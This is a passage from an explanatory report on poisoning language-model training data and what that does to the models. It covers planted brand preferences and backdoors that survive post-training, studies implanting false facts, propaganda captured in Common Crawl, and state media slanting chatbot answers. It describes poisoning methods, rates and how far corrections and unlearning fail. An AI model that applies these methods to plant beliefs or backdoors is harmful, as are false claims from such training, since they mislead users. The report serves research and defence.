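Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times as much planted text made almost no difference after tuning (2.3 points against 2.6). With only 20 test questions per pair of brands, shifts of that size are weak evidence of any lasting effect.

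The format of the planted text also mattered. The results in the table are for texts laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. The researchers also tested the texts without the labels, so that they read like ordinary comments. This format was the most natural and so the most likely to get through. It still shifted the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, by 18.2 points before tuning, but after tuning the shift was −0.3 points, which is no measurable effect.

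This is only partly reassuring. The largest of these models is tiny compared with a commercial assistant. The 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues used the conversation format and the 0.1% rate, and planted preferences did persist after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The test also measured which sentence a model assigned a higher probability, so a shift of a few points might never change the answer a user reads.

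### What is already in Common Crawl

These studies simulated attacks, but DFRLab looked for real propaganda in Common Crawl and then tested whether a model had learned any of it. The archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site grew much faster, so Common Crawl had collected only a fraction of it, and 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of a single crawl of two billion. Still, the network's pages clearly can get into Common Crawl, the first stage of reaching a model's training data.

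It is unknown whether models have learned from them. DFRLab needed a large model that had not been through post-training, because these models continue whatever text they are given and may reproduce passages they have memorized. It chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its English articles. DFRLab describes the model as about two generations behind the leading ones.

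It therefore tested older material. In January 2023, RT, the Russian state broadcaster, published an article repeating a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year. When given the opening sentence, the model completed the article almost word for word. This is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, though other websites may have copied the article, so Meta may not have got it from those 17 captures. Reciting the article also does not show that the model would present its claims as fact if someone asked about the laboratories, because a model can memorize both a false story and its debunking.

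DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the nearly 10,000 archived pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian campaign Doppelgänger. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing them, since models mainly reproduce text that was repeated many times in training. The test cannot detect subtler effects of training on the pages.

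The results were mixed for Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Its own articles load with a script, so Common Crawl archived the pages without the article text, much as it does with advertisements, and the model reproduced none of them. But the group's websites also carried paid press releases as ordinary text, and the model reproduced one almost word for word. That release promoted a documentary by CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, about the Iraq war. PR Newswire, a large distribution service, carried the same release, so the model may have learned it there. The model also reproduced company phone numbers and web addresses from announcements by firms linked to Glassbridge.

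DFRLab concludes that the Pravda articles in Common Crawl will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects important to Russian foreign policy. Its own results do not support that much confidence. It found near-perfect recall of one article with 17 captures but no recall of Doppelgänger content, which had almost 10,000 archived pages, so the number of archived pages is a poor predictor of what a model will learn.

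There is even less evidence from filtered training collections. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Nemotron, a curated collection from the chip company NVIDIA, for sites associated with the Pravda name. He found 30 matching documents per million in the part labelled high quality and 2 per million in the part labelled low quality. The quality filters may have favoured professional journalism rather than propaganda, since established newspapers in Ukrainian and Slovak also use the name Pravda. Those languages accounted for two thirds of the matches in his larger search of Common Crawl, where he classified only 2.68% of the matching documents as hardcore propaganda. A better test would search a filtered collection for known articles from the network, then look for their claims in a model trained on that collection and in an otherwise identical model trained without those articles.

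## What does false training data do to a model, and does it last?

If a campaign keeps publishing, its claims will turn up in each new batch of web text, so developers who update a model by continual pretraining may train it on the same planted claim repeatedly. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, reproduced this on a small scale. They took 52 well-established facts and gave each a plausible wrong alternative, such as Marseille for the capital of France or the tiger for the fastest animal. They wrote up both versions in several styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts, with about 900 texts for each fact. They then trained four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on only these texts, varying the share that gave the wrong answer.

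| Texts with the wrong answer | Model answers with the planted error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | more than 55%, up to 64% |

According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 50–100% of the data flips over 55% of answers, but at 50% the rate was only about half that. Whatever the mix, 25–35% of answers typically matched neither the correct version nor the false one, so the planted error mostly replaced the right answer rather than making the models vaguer.

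These percentages describe the balance between true and false text about a single fact, and that balance varies enormously across the web. Nobody could publish enough false text about Paris to outweigh the true text that already exists. But a seller who invents a product may write almost everything about it, which puts the product in the bottom row of the table, and the model has no earlier knowledge of the product for the false claims to displace.

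A model could prefer the right answer across many copies saved during training, then switch to the wrong one within a few. Training on only false texts produced a visible shift after about 1,000 of 12,000 steps. Early in training, models could also give fluent explanations for the error, for example that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Later the explanations stopped making sense, but the errors remained. When asked to justify Marseille as the capital of France, one model produced what looked like a travel-forum post, beginning "I'm planning a long weekend there".

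Churina and colleagues traced most of the change to the last of the layers through which a model processes text. They then tried activation patching, which copies a clean model's internal state into the poisoned model at a chosen layer while the poisoned model processes the question. This reversed up to 56.8% of the errors, but it worked less well where the model strongly preferred the wrong answer. Patching helps researchers locate the damage but is no use as a repair, because anyone who has the clean model can use that instead.

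The paper also attributes a large drop in commonsense reasoning to the false texts, but its control experiment suggests that most of the drop comes from training on such a narrow collection, whether true or false. On a standard test, the poisoned 3-billion-parameter models averaged 12 to 16 points below the original model. A model of the same size trained on true texts scored 15 to 17 points below it.

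### Wrong answers, but fewer wrong decisions

A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Berlin" may still behave as if the capital were Paris. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tests this with a guessing game. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A program then uses the answers to pick the best fit from eight cities on a board the model cannot see. The program can still pick the right city if one answer is wrong. Its rule never changes, so a different pick can only come from different answers.

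The researchers trained eight models on 1,000 extra statements naming a false capital for each target country, and trained matching models on the same number of true statements. The table shows six of the eight. In the last two columns, the first figure is for true training and the second for false training.

| Model (parameters) | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Game picks false capital | Game picks right capital |
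|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2 (9 billion) | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear (48 billion) | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

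When asked directly, all eight models favoured the false capital 95.8–100% of the time, but false picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

Some of this gap comes from the tests. The direct questions were sentence openings much like the training statements, and they compared only two cities. The game tolerates errors, so several answers must lean the wrong way before the pick changes. But the gap appears even in single questions. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model leaned towards the false side on 42% of boards, compared with 27–29% for models trained on true statements.

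False training also produced wrong answers other than the planted one. Gemma-2's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it chose the planted capital only 10 points more often. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the model can choose a third city. Someone investigating that mistake would have no obvious reason to suspect planted text.

A model could pass the direct test for a country and still pick the planted answer on a board. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which a correct pick changed to the planted one. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked 1.5-billion-parameter models for the currency or continent of a country's capital, 63 of 231 answers matched the false city if the models had to name the capital first, compared with one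 if they gave only the answer.

General benchmarks would probably not reveal any of this. On a broad exam of 14,042 questions, a model trained on false capitals scored 4.4 points below the original model but only 0.3 points below one trained on true capitals.

### A story that outlives its number

Tian and Rizoiu also worked with real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

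The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 short passages from the posts, mixed into neutral text where they made up 1.76% of the training tokens. For comparison, they trained separate copies on corrected versions of the posts and on neutral text alone. They repeated each kind of training three times and gave every model 12 prompts, mostly requests for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires. Ten of the prompts did not mention arson.

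| Training text | Answers claiming arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the original figure of 183 arrests. Others reported 13, 18 or 133, so a check that searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but said the people were arrested for arson produced arrest claims in 58% of answers. Passages that gave the inflated number but described charges rather than arrests produced none. The arrest claims came from the wording, so an audit that checks only figures could miss their source.

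The evidence comes from one small model and one story, and the results varied widely between training runs (5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12). The model also often produced made-up numbers. After training on the corrected posts, half of its answers still gave the wrong number of people charged.

That weakness also complicates the paper's finding that decisions stayed wrong even as the models gave the false number less often. The researchers asked the models how many people were charged and checked whether the replies exceeded thresholds of 50 and 100, which the true figure does not. As training went on, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, while wrong outcomes rose from 78 of 96 to 86. But wrong outcomes also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the posts did not cause all of the increase.

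The models trained on false posts did better when the researchers put the correct legal categories in the prompt, and none of their 12 answers included a claim that people had been arrested for arson. An assistant that retrieves a good source may therefore avoid repeating a falsehood that remains in its weights.

### Why some false claims go deeper

Some safety researchers implant false facts in models to learn whether they can control what a model treats as true. This has produced much deeper effects than the capital game did. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 machine-written documents about a single false fact, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, written as if the fact were true. They did this for 24 false facts.

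One of the false facts implanted in the model was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested the model on tasks that depended on the temperature but weren't direct questions about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and the implanted facts generally affected the results. Most persisted after the model was warned that it had just been trained on something false, and most persisted after four rounds of argument from another model. In a separate reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

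Models absorbed false claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse-cube law used the law in physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Whether this amounts to belief depends on how belief is defined. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies, which researchers struggle to measure, rather than distinct beliefs that anyone could look up.

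The variety of the documents probably explains much of the difference from the capital game. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents spread a claim into related tasks better than training on paraphrases of the same text. The capital statements in the Qwen2.5 experiments used five sentence templates, and true statements about the same countries stayed in the training data. If variety matters most, a thousand near-copies of an article should have less effect than a smaller set of apparent reviews, test reports and customer stories that support one another. The fake articles about the Apollo-9 wristband were of the second kind, although they were aimed at search.

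Still, 40,000 documents is a lot for one fact. Common Crawl held roughly that many pages from the Pravda network's English-language site, but those covered many different stories.

Models seem to abandon false claims more easily when the claims come from a prompt than when they are trained into the weights. In the same study, models often abandoned claims supplied only through a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts given in this way. This worked better than prompting alone, but under repeated push-back the models still abandoned the claims more readily than models that had the claims trained into their weights. A retrieved web page also reaches the model as text in its context, so a sceptical user may have a better chance of correcting an assistant that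 has read a bad page than one trained on it, though neither study tested this with web pages.

### Does post-training remove it?

In experiments from 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived post-training. Two other planted behaviours, producing gibberish and revealing the prompt, also survived, but compliance with harmful requests did not measurably survive.

Of the attacks in the paper, planting preferences most resembles commercial or political manipulation because it needs no trigger. The planted texts favoured one printer brand over another, for example, or claimed that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, and the finished models showed the same preferences on questions outside the training set. The much lower share of 0.001% in the paper's abstract applies only to making models produce gibberish.

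Later results are mixed on whether further training removes planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues put a backdoored 6.9-billion-parameter model through a simplified form of alignment training, and the backdoor almost stopped working. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, disabled a backdoor planted during instruction tuning. But the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' study survived three stages of clean post-training. For ordinary brand preferences, Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed most of the shift in their larger models. These studies used different models, amounts of text and planted behaviours, so they don't show which of these differences matters most. They do show that post-training can't be relied on to remove planted behaviour.

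In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, an open training collection, with false medical text, and the resulting models were more likely to produce medical errors. NYU Langone, the medical centre that publicized the work, describes the result as "a significantly greater risk of medical harm", but the study had clinicians judge generated text and did not observe any patients. Even such a small share can be a lot of text, since 0.001% of a trillion tokens is 10 million tokens, as much as 200,000 short reader comments.

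*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a different kind of attack. Researchers inserted false biomedical facts by directly editing 1.1% of a model's weights, which someone who can only publish web pages cannot do.

### Is full retraining the only repair?

Graf and colleagues suggest that repair may require a new model. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular training data from a finished model, offers some support for this. *Potion* (2024) describes earlier tests in which two leading methods failed to remove the effect of poisoned data and a third had limited success but badly damaged the model. These tests are weak evidence about chatbots because they used classifiers, which assign labels.

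Further training on other text does not reliably remove a falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu kept training poisoned models on text that did not mention the affected countries, the number of answers beginning with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true statements corrected the direct answers, but its effect on the game depended on how the researchers had introduced the error. In one version, they had replaced the true statements with false ones. After correction, these models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons but picked it in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had the same correction but no training on false statements picked it in 88.4% of games.

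The paper describes this as a failure to restore decisions, but the correction itself broke an ability that the false training had left mostly intact. Before correction, the poisoned models picked the right capital in 81–94% of games. Afterward, their yes-or-no answers were close to random. They had not returned to the old falsehood, since only 25 of 825 games ended with the planted capital.

In the other version, the researchers added false statements and kept the true ones, which is more like the web. After correction, the models preferred the true capital 98.8% of the time, and their game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Both versions used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three training runs. In tests on Llama and Gemma, correction also worsened the decisions of models that had never seen the false statements, so heavy training on a few facts is risky in itself.

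Traces of the error can also remain after a successful correction. In the second version, the corrected models favored the true capital by a much smaller margin than models with no false training. They also used the false capital more often when told to, on 125 of 165 boards compared with 72 for the models with no false training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found something similar with facts updated by further training. A model could give the new answer when asked a question but accept both the old and the new answer as correct when asked to check them.

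Full retraining is therefore not the only way to correct what users read. Further training on true statements can fix a direct answer, and an accurate source in the prompt can override false information in the model's weights. However, none of these studies demonstrates a method short of full retraining that removes every trace of the false information. If the planted text arrived in a recent update, an intermediate option is to return to a saved copy of the previous model and repeat the update without the bad pages. All of these repairs depend on someone first noticing which claim is false.

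### How far are these experiments from real exposure?

Most of the models in these experiments saw far more concentrated falsehood than a commercial model would meet on the web.

| Experiment | False text in the training data | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | 10–100% of texts | 7 billion |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | about 35% of tokens | 48 billion |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | 1.76% of tokens | 1.5 billion |
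| Slocum and colleagues | 50% of documents | 70 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues, preferences | 0.1% of tokens | 7 billion |

The Pravda network's share of a large crawl, by comparison, was about 0.002% before any filtering.

The absolute amounts look much less extreme. All the false bushfire passages together contained 4,500 tokens, about as much as 90 short reader comments. The false statements about each capital came to at most 20,000 tokens, and the models were trained on them three times. A GEO vendor could publish either amount in a day. The experiments are unrealistic in that the models were trained on so little else, and in most of them the false text came at the end of training, so no later text diluted it.

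The main uncertainty in applying these results is therefore whether the share of false material in the training data matters more than the total amount. If the amount matters more, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, a modest campaign about an obscure subject could affect a very large model. But nobody has tested false claims against competing true ones at commercial scale.

It is also unclear how model size changes the effect of false training data. In the capital game, the smallest model changed its decisions most, but Slocum and colleagues found that implanting facts worked better in larger models. The largest model in the game, Kimi-Linear, uses only about 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters at a time, so its results are weak evidence of how the leading commercial models would respond.

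## Does state control of the media already shape commercial models?

Campaigns aimed at chatbots are only a few years old, but governments that control their country's press have been publishing large amounts of text online for much longer, mostly without chatbots in mind. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues present evidence that this text already affects commercial models. They call the effect institutional influence, meaning that an institution can change a model it neither owns nor regulates by shaping the text the model learns from.

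The paper combines six studies. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that none of the studies could prove the claim alone.

### From the party press to training data

China's Publicity Department scripts some news articles that many outlets carry. The researchers searched for a set of these articles, and for the contents of the Communist Party's study app, Xuexi Qiangguo, in CulturaX, an open training collection with 189.5 million Chinese-language documents. They compared documents by five-word sequences and counted a match at a similarity score of 0.2 or more, where 1 means identical. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents mentioning the party's plenums, 24% matched, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website.

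News reports often repeat that the share of documents matching state media is 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia, but the ratio is large partly because Wikipedia supplies only about 0.04% of the documents. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports a more useful figure: only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread through reposts and ordinary web pages, so a developer who blocked every state outlet would still collect most of the material.

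A low similarity threshold will also catch some documents that only quote an official text, perhaps to criticize it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so CulturaX can't show what their models were trained on. The researchers therefore tested the commercial models directly. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first half of each of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. The models completed 3–10% of the state media phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they did the general ones. Such text was very probably in their training data, though official Chinese is formulaic, so a model may sometimes predict an ending it hasn't memorized. As with the RT article that Llama reproduced, memorization alone doesn't show an effect on other answers.

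Only one of the six studies directly tests causation. The researchers took Llama-2-13b, an open model trained on little or no Chinese state media, and further pretrained separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave a more favourable answer about Chinese politics than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The original described China as an autocratic country, but after 64,000 scripted documents the model described it as a democracy.

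*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three kinds of text made answers more favourable, with scripted news having the largest effect. Some of the 80% therefore comes from training on more Chinese text, whoever wrote it. The percentage measures how often answers shifted, not how far. The researchers also note that models are more easily influenced by recently added documents. The effect did spread to other languages, most strongly to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

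### The same question in two languages

The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they looked for an effect that training on state media should have. If Chinese state media has influenced a model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing the language of the prompt and judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, their judgments were no different from chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more flattering in Chinese.

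Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that, with language models as judges, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for real users' questions, taken from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers' own choice of questions is therefore unlikely to have produced the gap.

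*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) found a less clear pattern. Lim and Röttger asked four models to write letters, reports and other texts in both languages about 60 political issues. The table shows how often the models presented only the positive side.

| Model | US issues: English → Chinese | China issues: English → Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.2% → 18.5% | 6.0% → 22.1% |
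| Llama-3.3 | 10.7% → 15.8% | 7.0% → 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1% → 11.1% | 10.9% → 30.2% |
| Qwen-3 | 4.1% → 9.2% | 6.3% → 29.5% |

For the two American models, the increase on US issues was about half the increase on China issues. If models are generally more positive in Chinese when they write this kind of text, that tendency would explain about half of the shift on China, but state media would still be needed to explain the rest.

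A difference between a model's answers in two languages also doesn't show which answer is more accurate. English-language writing about China has its own slant, and none of these comparisons measured factual accuracy.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

To test whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. They gave GPT and Claude models 6,051 political prompts in English and in each country's language. The lower a country's press freedom score, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable to the government as those in English, or slightly less so.

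This result is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from those with a free press in other ways. For example, some of their languages have little text online, and a model trained on little text in a language may write blander answers in it.

A shortage of text can also increase the influence of state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) matched a list of state outlets' websites against FineWeb and its multilingual version, two large open training collections. State outlets supplied 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, mostly from outlets under state editorial control. They also supplied 7.7% of pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, but all of those came from an independent public broadcaster. In Chinese, the figure was only 0.2%, close to what Waight and colleagues' results would imply for official sites alone (12% of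 1.64%, or about 0.2%).

### Newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and the companies had largely retired the tested models by the time it appeared. The researchers therefore repeated the work on models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This figure measures how consistently answers become more favourable as press freedom falls across countries, not how slanted the answers are.

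The method had changed somewhat. *Cross-National Audit* explains that the new analysis drops questions a model refused to answer and, for most models, averages the verdicts of six judge models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions, so its results cover only the questions it answered.

*Model Audit* found that all nine of the newer models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was the more favourable in 59% of comparisons, because its English answers already praised China's "whole-process people's democracy". Direct state control is a likely reason for this praise, since Chinese law requires developers to restrict politically sensitive content. *Cross-Model Audit* ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most pro-China model in both languages. A small gap between languages can therefore mean either that a model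 has no slant or that it has the same slant in both.

The newer models also completed far more state-media phrases from memory. Larger models generally memorize more, but *Memorization Evidence* describes changes to the test that make the increase hard to measure. The newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and a match anywhere in the output counted. Comparisons within a single model don't have this problem, and in those, models still complete state-media phrases at least as often as ordinary web text.

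### Is post-training the real cause?

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that national bias comes mainly from post-training. They tested seven small open models before and after post-training, giving each one invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asking which side had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for China at that stage, despite being trained mainly on Chinese text. After post-training, it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

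This is strong evidence against the idea that Chinese text automatically produces a pro-China model. It is weaker evidence against Waight and colleagues, because judging an invented border incident is different from describing Xi Jinping's record, and Bladon and Bent accept that their test may miss biases in the untuned models. In their results, all seven untuned models leaned slightly further towards China when the prompts were in Chinese. The influence of Chinese training text could explain this, but so could a slant in the translated prompts.

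Developers' caution about local laws is another possible cause. For *An Export We Don't Want*, Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models for material criticizing political leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about freer ones. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where those laws don't apply. Gemini 3 Pro's refusals about Thailand and Cambodia often cited laws against insulting the monarch. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, which suggests that developers' choices matter more here than the web text the models share.

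Some other language differences look like the result of shared training text. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral texts fell between the two sides. The prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. The models came from nine developers in five countries, yet the average of ten models predicted the eleventh's pattern fairly well (a correlation of 0.61). The patterns should differ more if each company's post-training were responsible. But all the models received the same translated phrases, which may have made their patterns more alike, and the topics were issues such as immigration and gender rather than governments. The pattern also did not follow known groupings of cultural values.

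Text in a language can also be slanted without censorship. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that Turkish documents may more often support Turkey's claims in the Aegean, and Greek documents Greece's, simply because of who writes in each language. State control probably explains part of the gap in answers about governments, but research so far hasn't established how much.

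### Decades of publishing against a campaign

Ordinary state media makes up far more training data than the campaigns that worry people most. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb, which covers crawls from 2013 to 2025, while DFRLab found about 40,000 pages from the Pravda network's English site in Common Crawl. Even if half of the state outlets' pages are repeat captures, they outnumber the network's by about a hundred to one, and they have already passed a developer's filters. Page counts are only a rough guide, and a campaign can still have more influence on an obscure subject. On broad subjects, such as how a government is usually described, the older and larger body of state media text is more likely to matter.

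This material will also be harder to remove. A developer can block a few hundred Pravda sites, but the Chinese results show official wording on millions of pages with no visible connection to the state.

Some of the text that competes with controlled state media is disappearing from web crawls. Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and much of the recent change came from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. But all state media together fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages, so controlled outlets only rose from about 0.14% to 0.18% of the total. These figures also depend on classification, because the US agency that runs Voice of America is counted as controlled for the whole period based on its status in 2025.

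Assistants that search the web show a similar imbalance. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 2,961 citations in 16 countries and found that AI systems asked in the national language cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. The systems cited state outlets about as often as expected from their traffic, but cited commercial outlets much less often than expected. When users asked in English, the state-controlled share of citations fell from 16.7% to 6.0%.

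### Does this count as manipulation?

Margaret Roberts, one of the Nature paper's authors, told UC San Diego that the study is not evidence that governments control their media "with chatbots in mind". Most of this material is therefore not planted content, although the Pravda network may be an exception.

State-controlled media still has much in common with the Orvelin seller's twenty "independent" sites. A party newspaper names its publisher, but an unmarked repost hides the sponsor, and thousands of reposts look like agreement. Co-author Brandon Stewart says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". The government meant to influence its citizens, and its material entered the model's training data by accident, but that makes little difference to someone reading the model's answer.

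Censorship is even further from the usual idea of manipulation, because it removes content rather than adding it. A developer can filter out a propaganda article but cannot restore the criticism that a censor kept off the web. Influence on models that began as a side effect of media control may also become deliberate. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes the researchers' concern that influence over AI answers gives political actors a new reason to shape what is freely available online.

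Part of the argument also applies to powerful institutions in free countries. A large company or a ministry can fill the web with press releases that other sites copy without attribution. But it usually can't stop others from publishing the opposite, so the training data also contains criticism of its version. This is a large difference, but it gives no protection on subjects that critics ignore or cover only behind paywalls.

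A culture's output can also influence models without any central control. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese changed this only slightly. The press-freedom audit could not have detected this kind of slant because it used the English answers as its baseline.

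## Can contamination feed on itself?

Suppose an assistant tells a wellness blogger that Orvelin lowers blood pressure, and the blogger repeats the claim in an article. The article, which the seller had no part in writing, looks like a second source, and other assistants can now retrieve it or train on it. If this happens often enough, a false claim could keep spreading after its sponsor stops publishing.

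One hoax went through most of these steps. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes, and uploaded two fake studies of it. Within weeks, Futurism reports, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, and peer-reviewed papers later cited the studies. Smithsonian Magazine notes that the studies thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, so the scientists who cited them had evidently not read them. It isn't clear whether those scientists found the studies through an ordinary search or through a chatbot, which would complete the loop.

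People seem to publish AI output without checking it. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate rose most sharply in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. Nobody planted these references, but an author who doesn't check whether a cited paper exists is unlikely to catch a planted claim.

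### How much of the web does AI write?

Estimates of the AI-generated share of web content range from 10% to 50%, partly because they count different things. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* sampled English pages of any age. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covered only newly published English websites, and Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covered only new English articles. All four include some text that AI edited rather than wrote.

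| Source | Pages counted | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, first half of 2025 | 35% |
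| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

The figures of 10% and 33% for English pages are hard to reconcile, because both come from Common Crawl and rely largely on the same detector. Pew did not correct for AI text that the detector missed. If it missed a little over a quarter, as the benchmarks in the other study suggest, Pew's 10% would become about 14%. The rest of the gap must come from other choices, such as how readily each team flagged a page. Pew's setting flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The other team's setting flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, and the team relied on a statistical correction to remove the false alarms. The larger study also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The true share of English pages could lie anywhere between the two figures.

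The trend is disputed too. In Graphite's data, the AI share of new articles rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near half since early 2025 (49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later). Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share across all pages grew faster over time, by 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 and 8.1 afterwards. The share across all pages can keep rising towards half while the share of new articles stays flat, because new pages are added to old ones. But this doesn't explain why growth sped up, unless AI text is spreading to pages that are not articles, such as product descriptions. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* adds that many articles now mix human and AI writing, which makes any single percentage less meaningful.

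AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. These sites account for about four fifths of its growth since 2021. It now appears on up to 27.5% of their pages, compared with 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and about 6% on American government and university sites. In a data void, such sites may be the only sources an assistant can find.

### How much of it do assistants cite?

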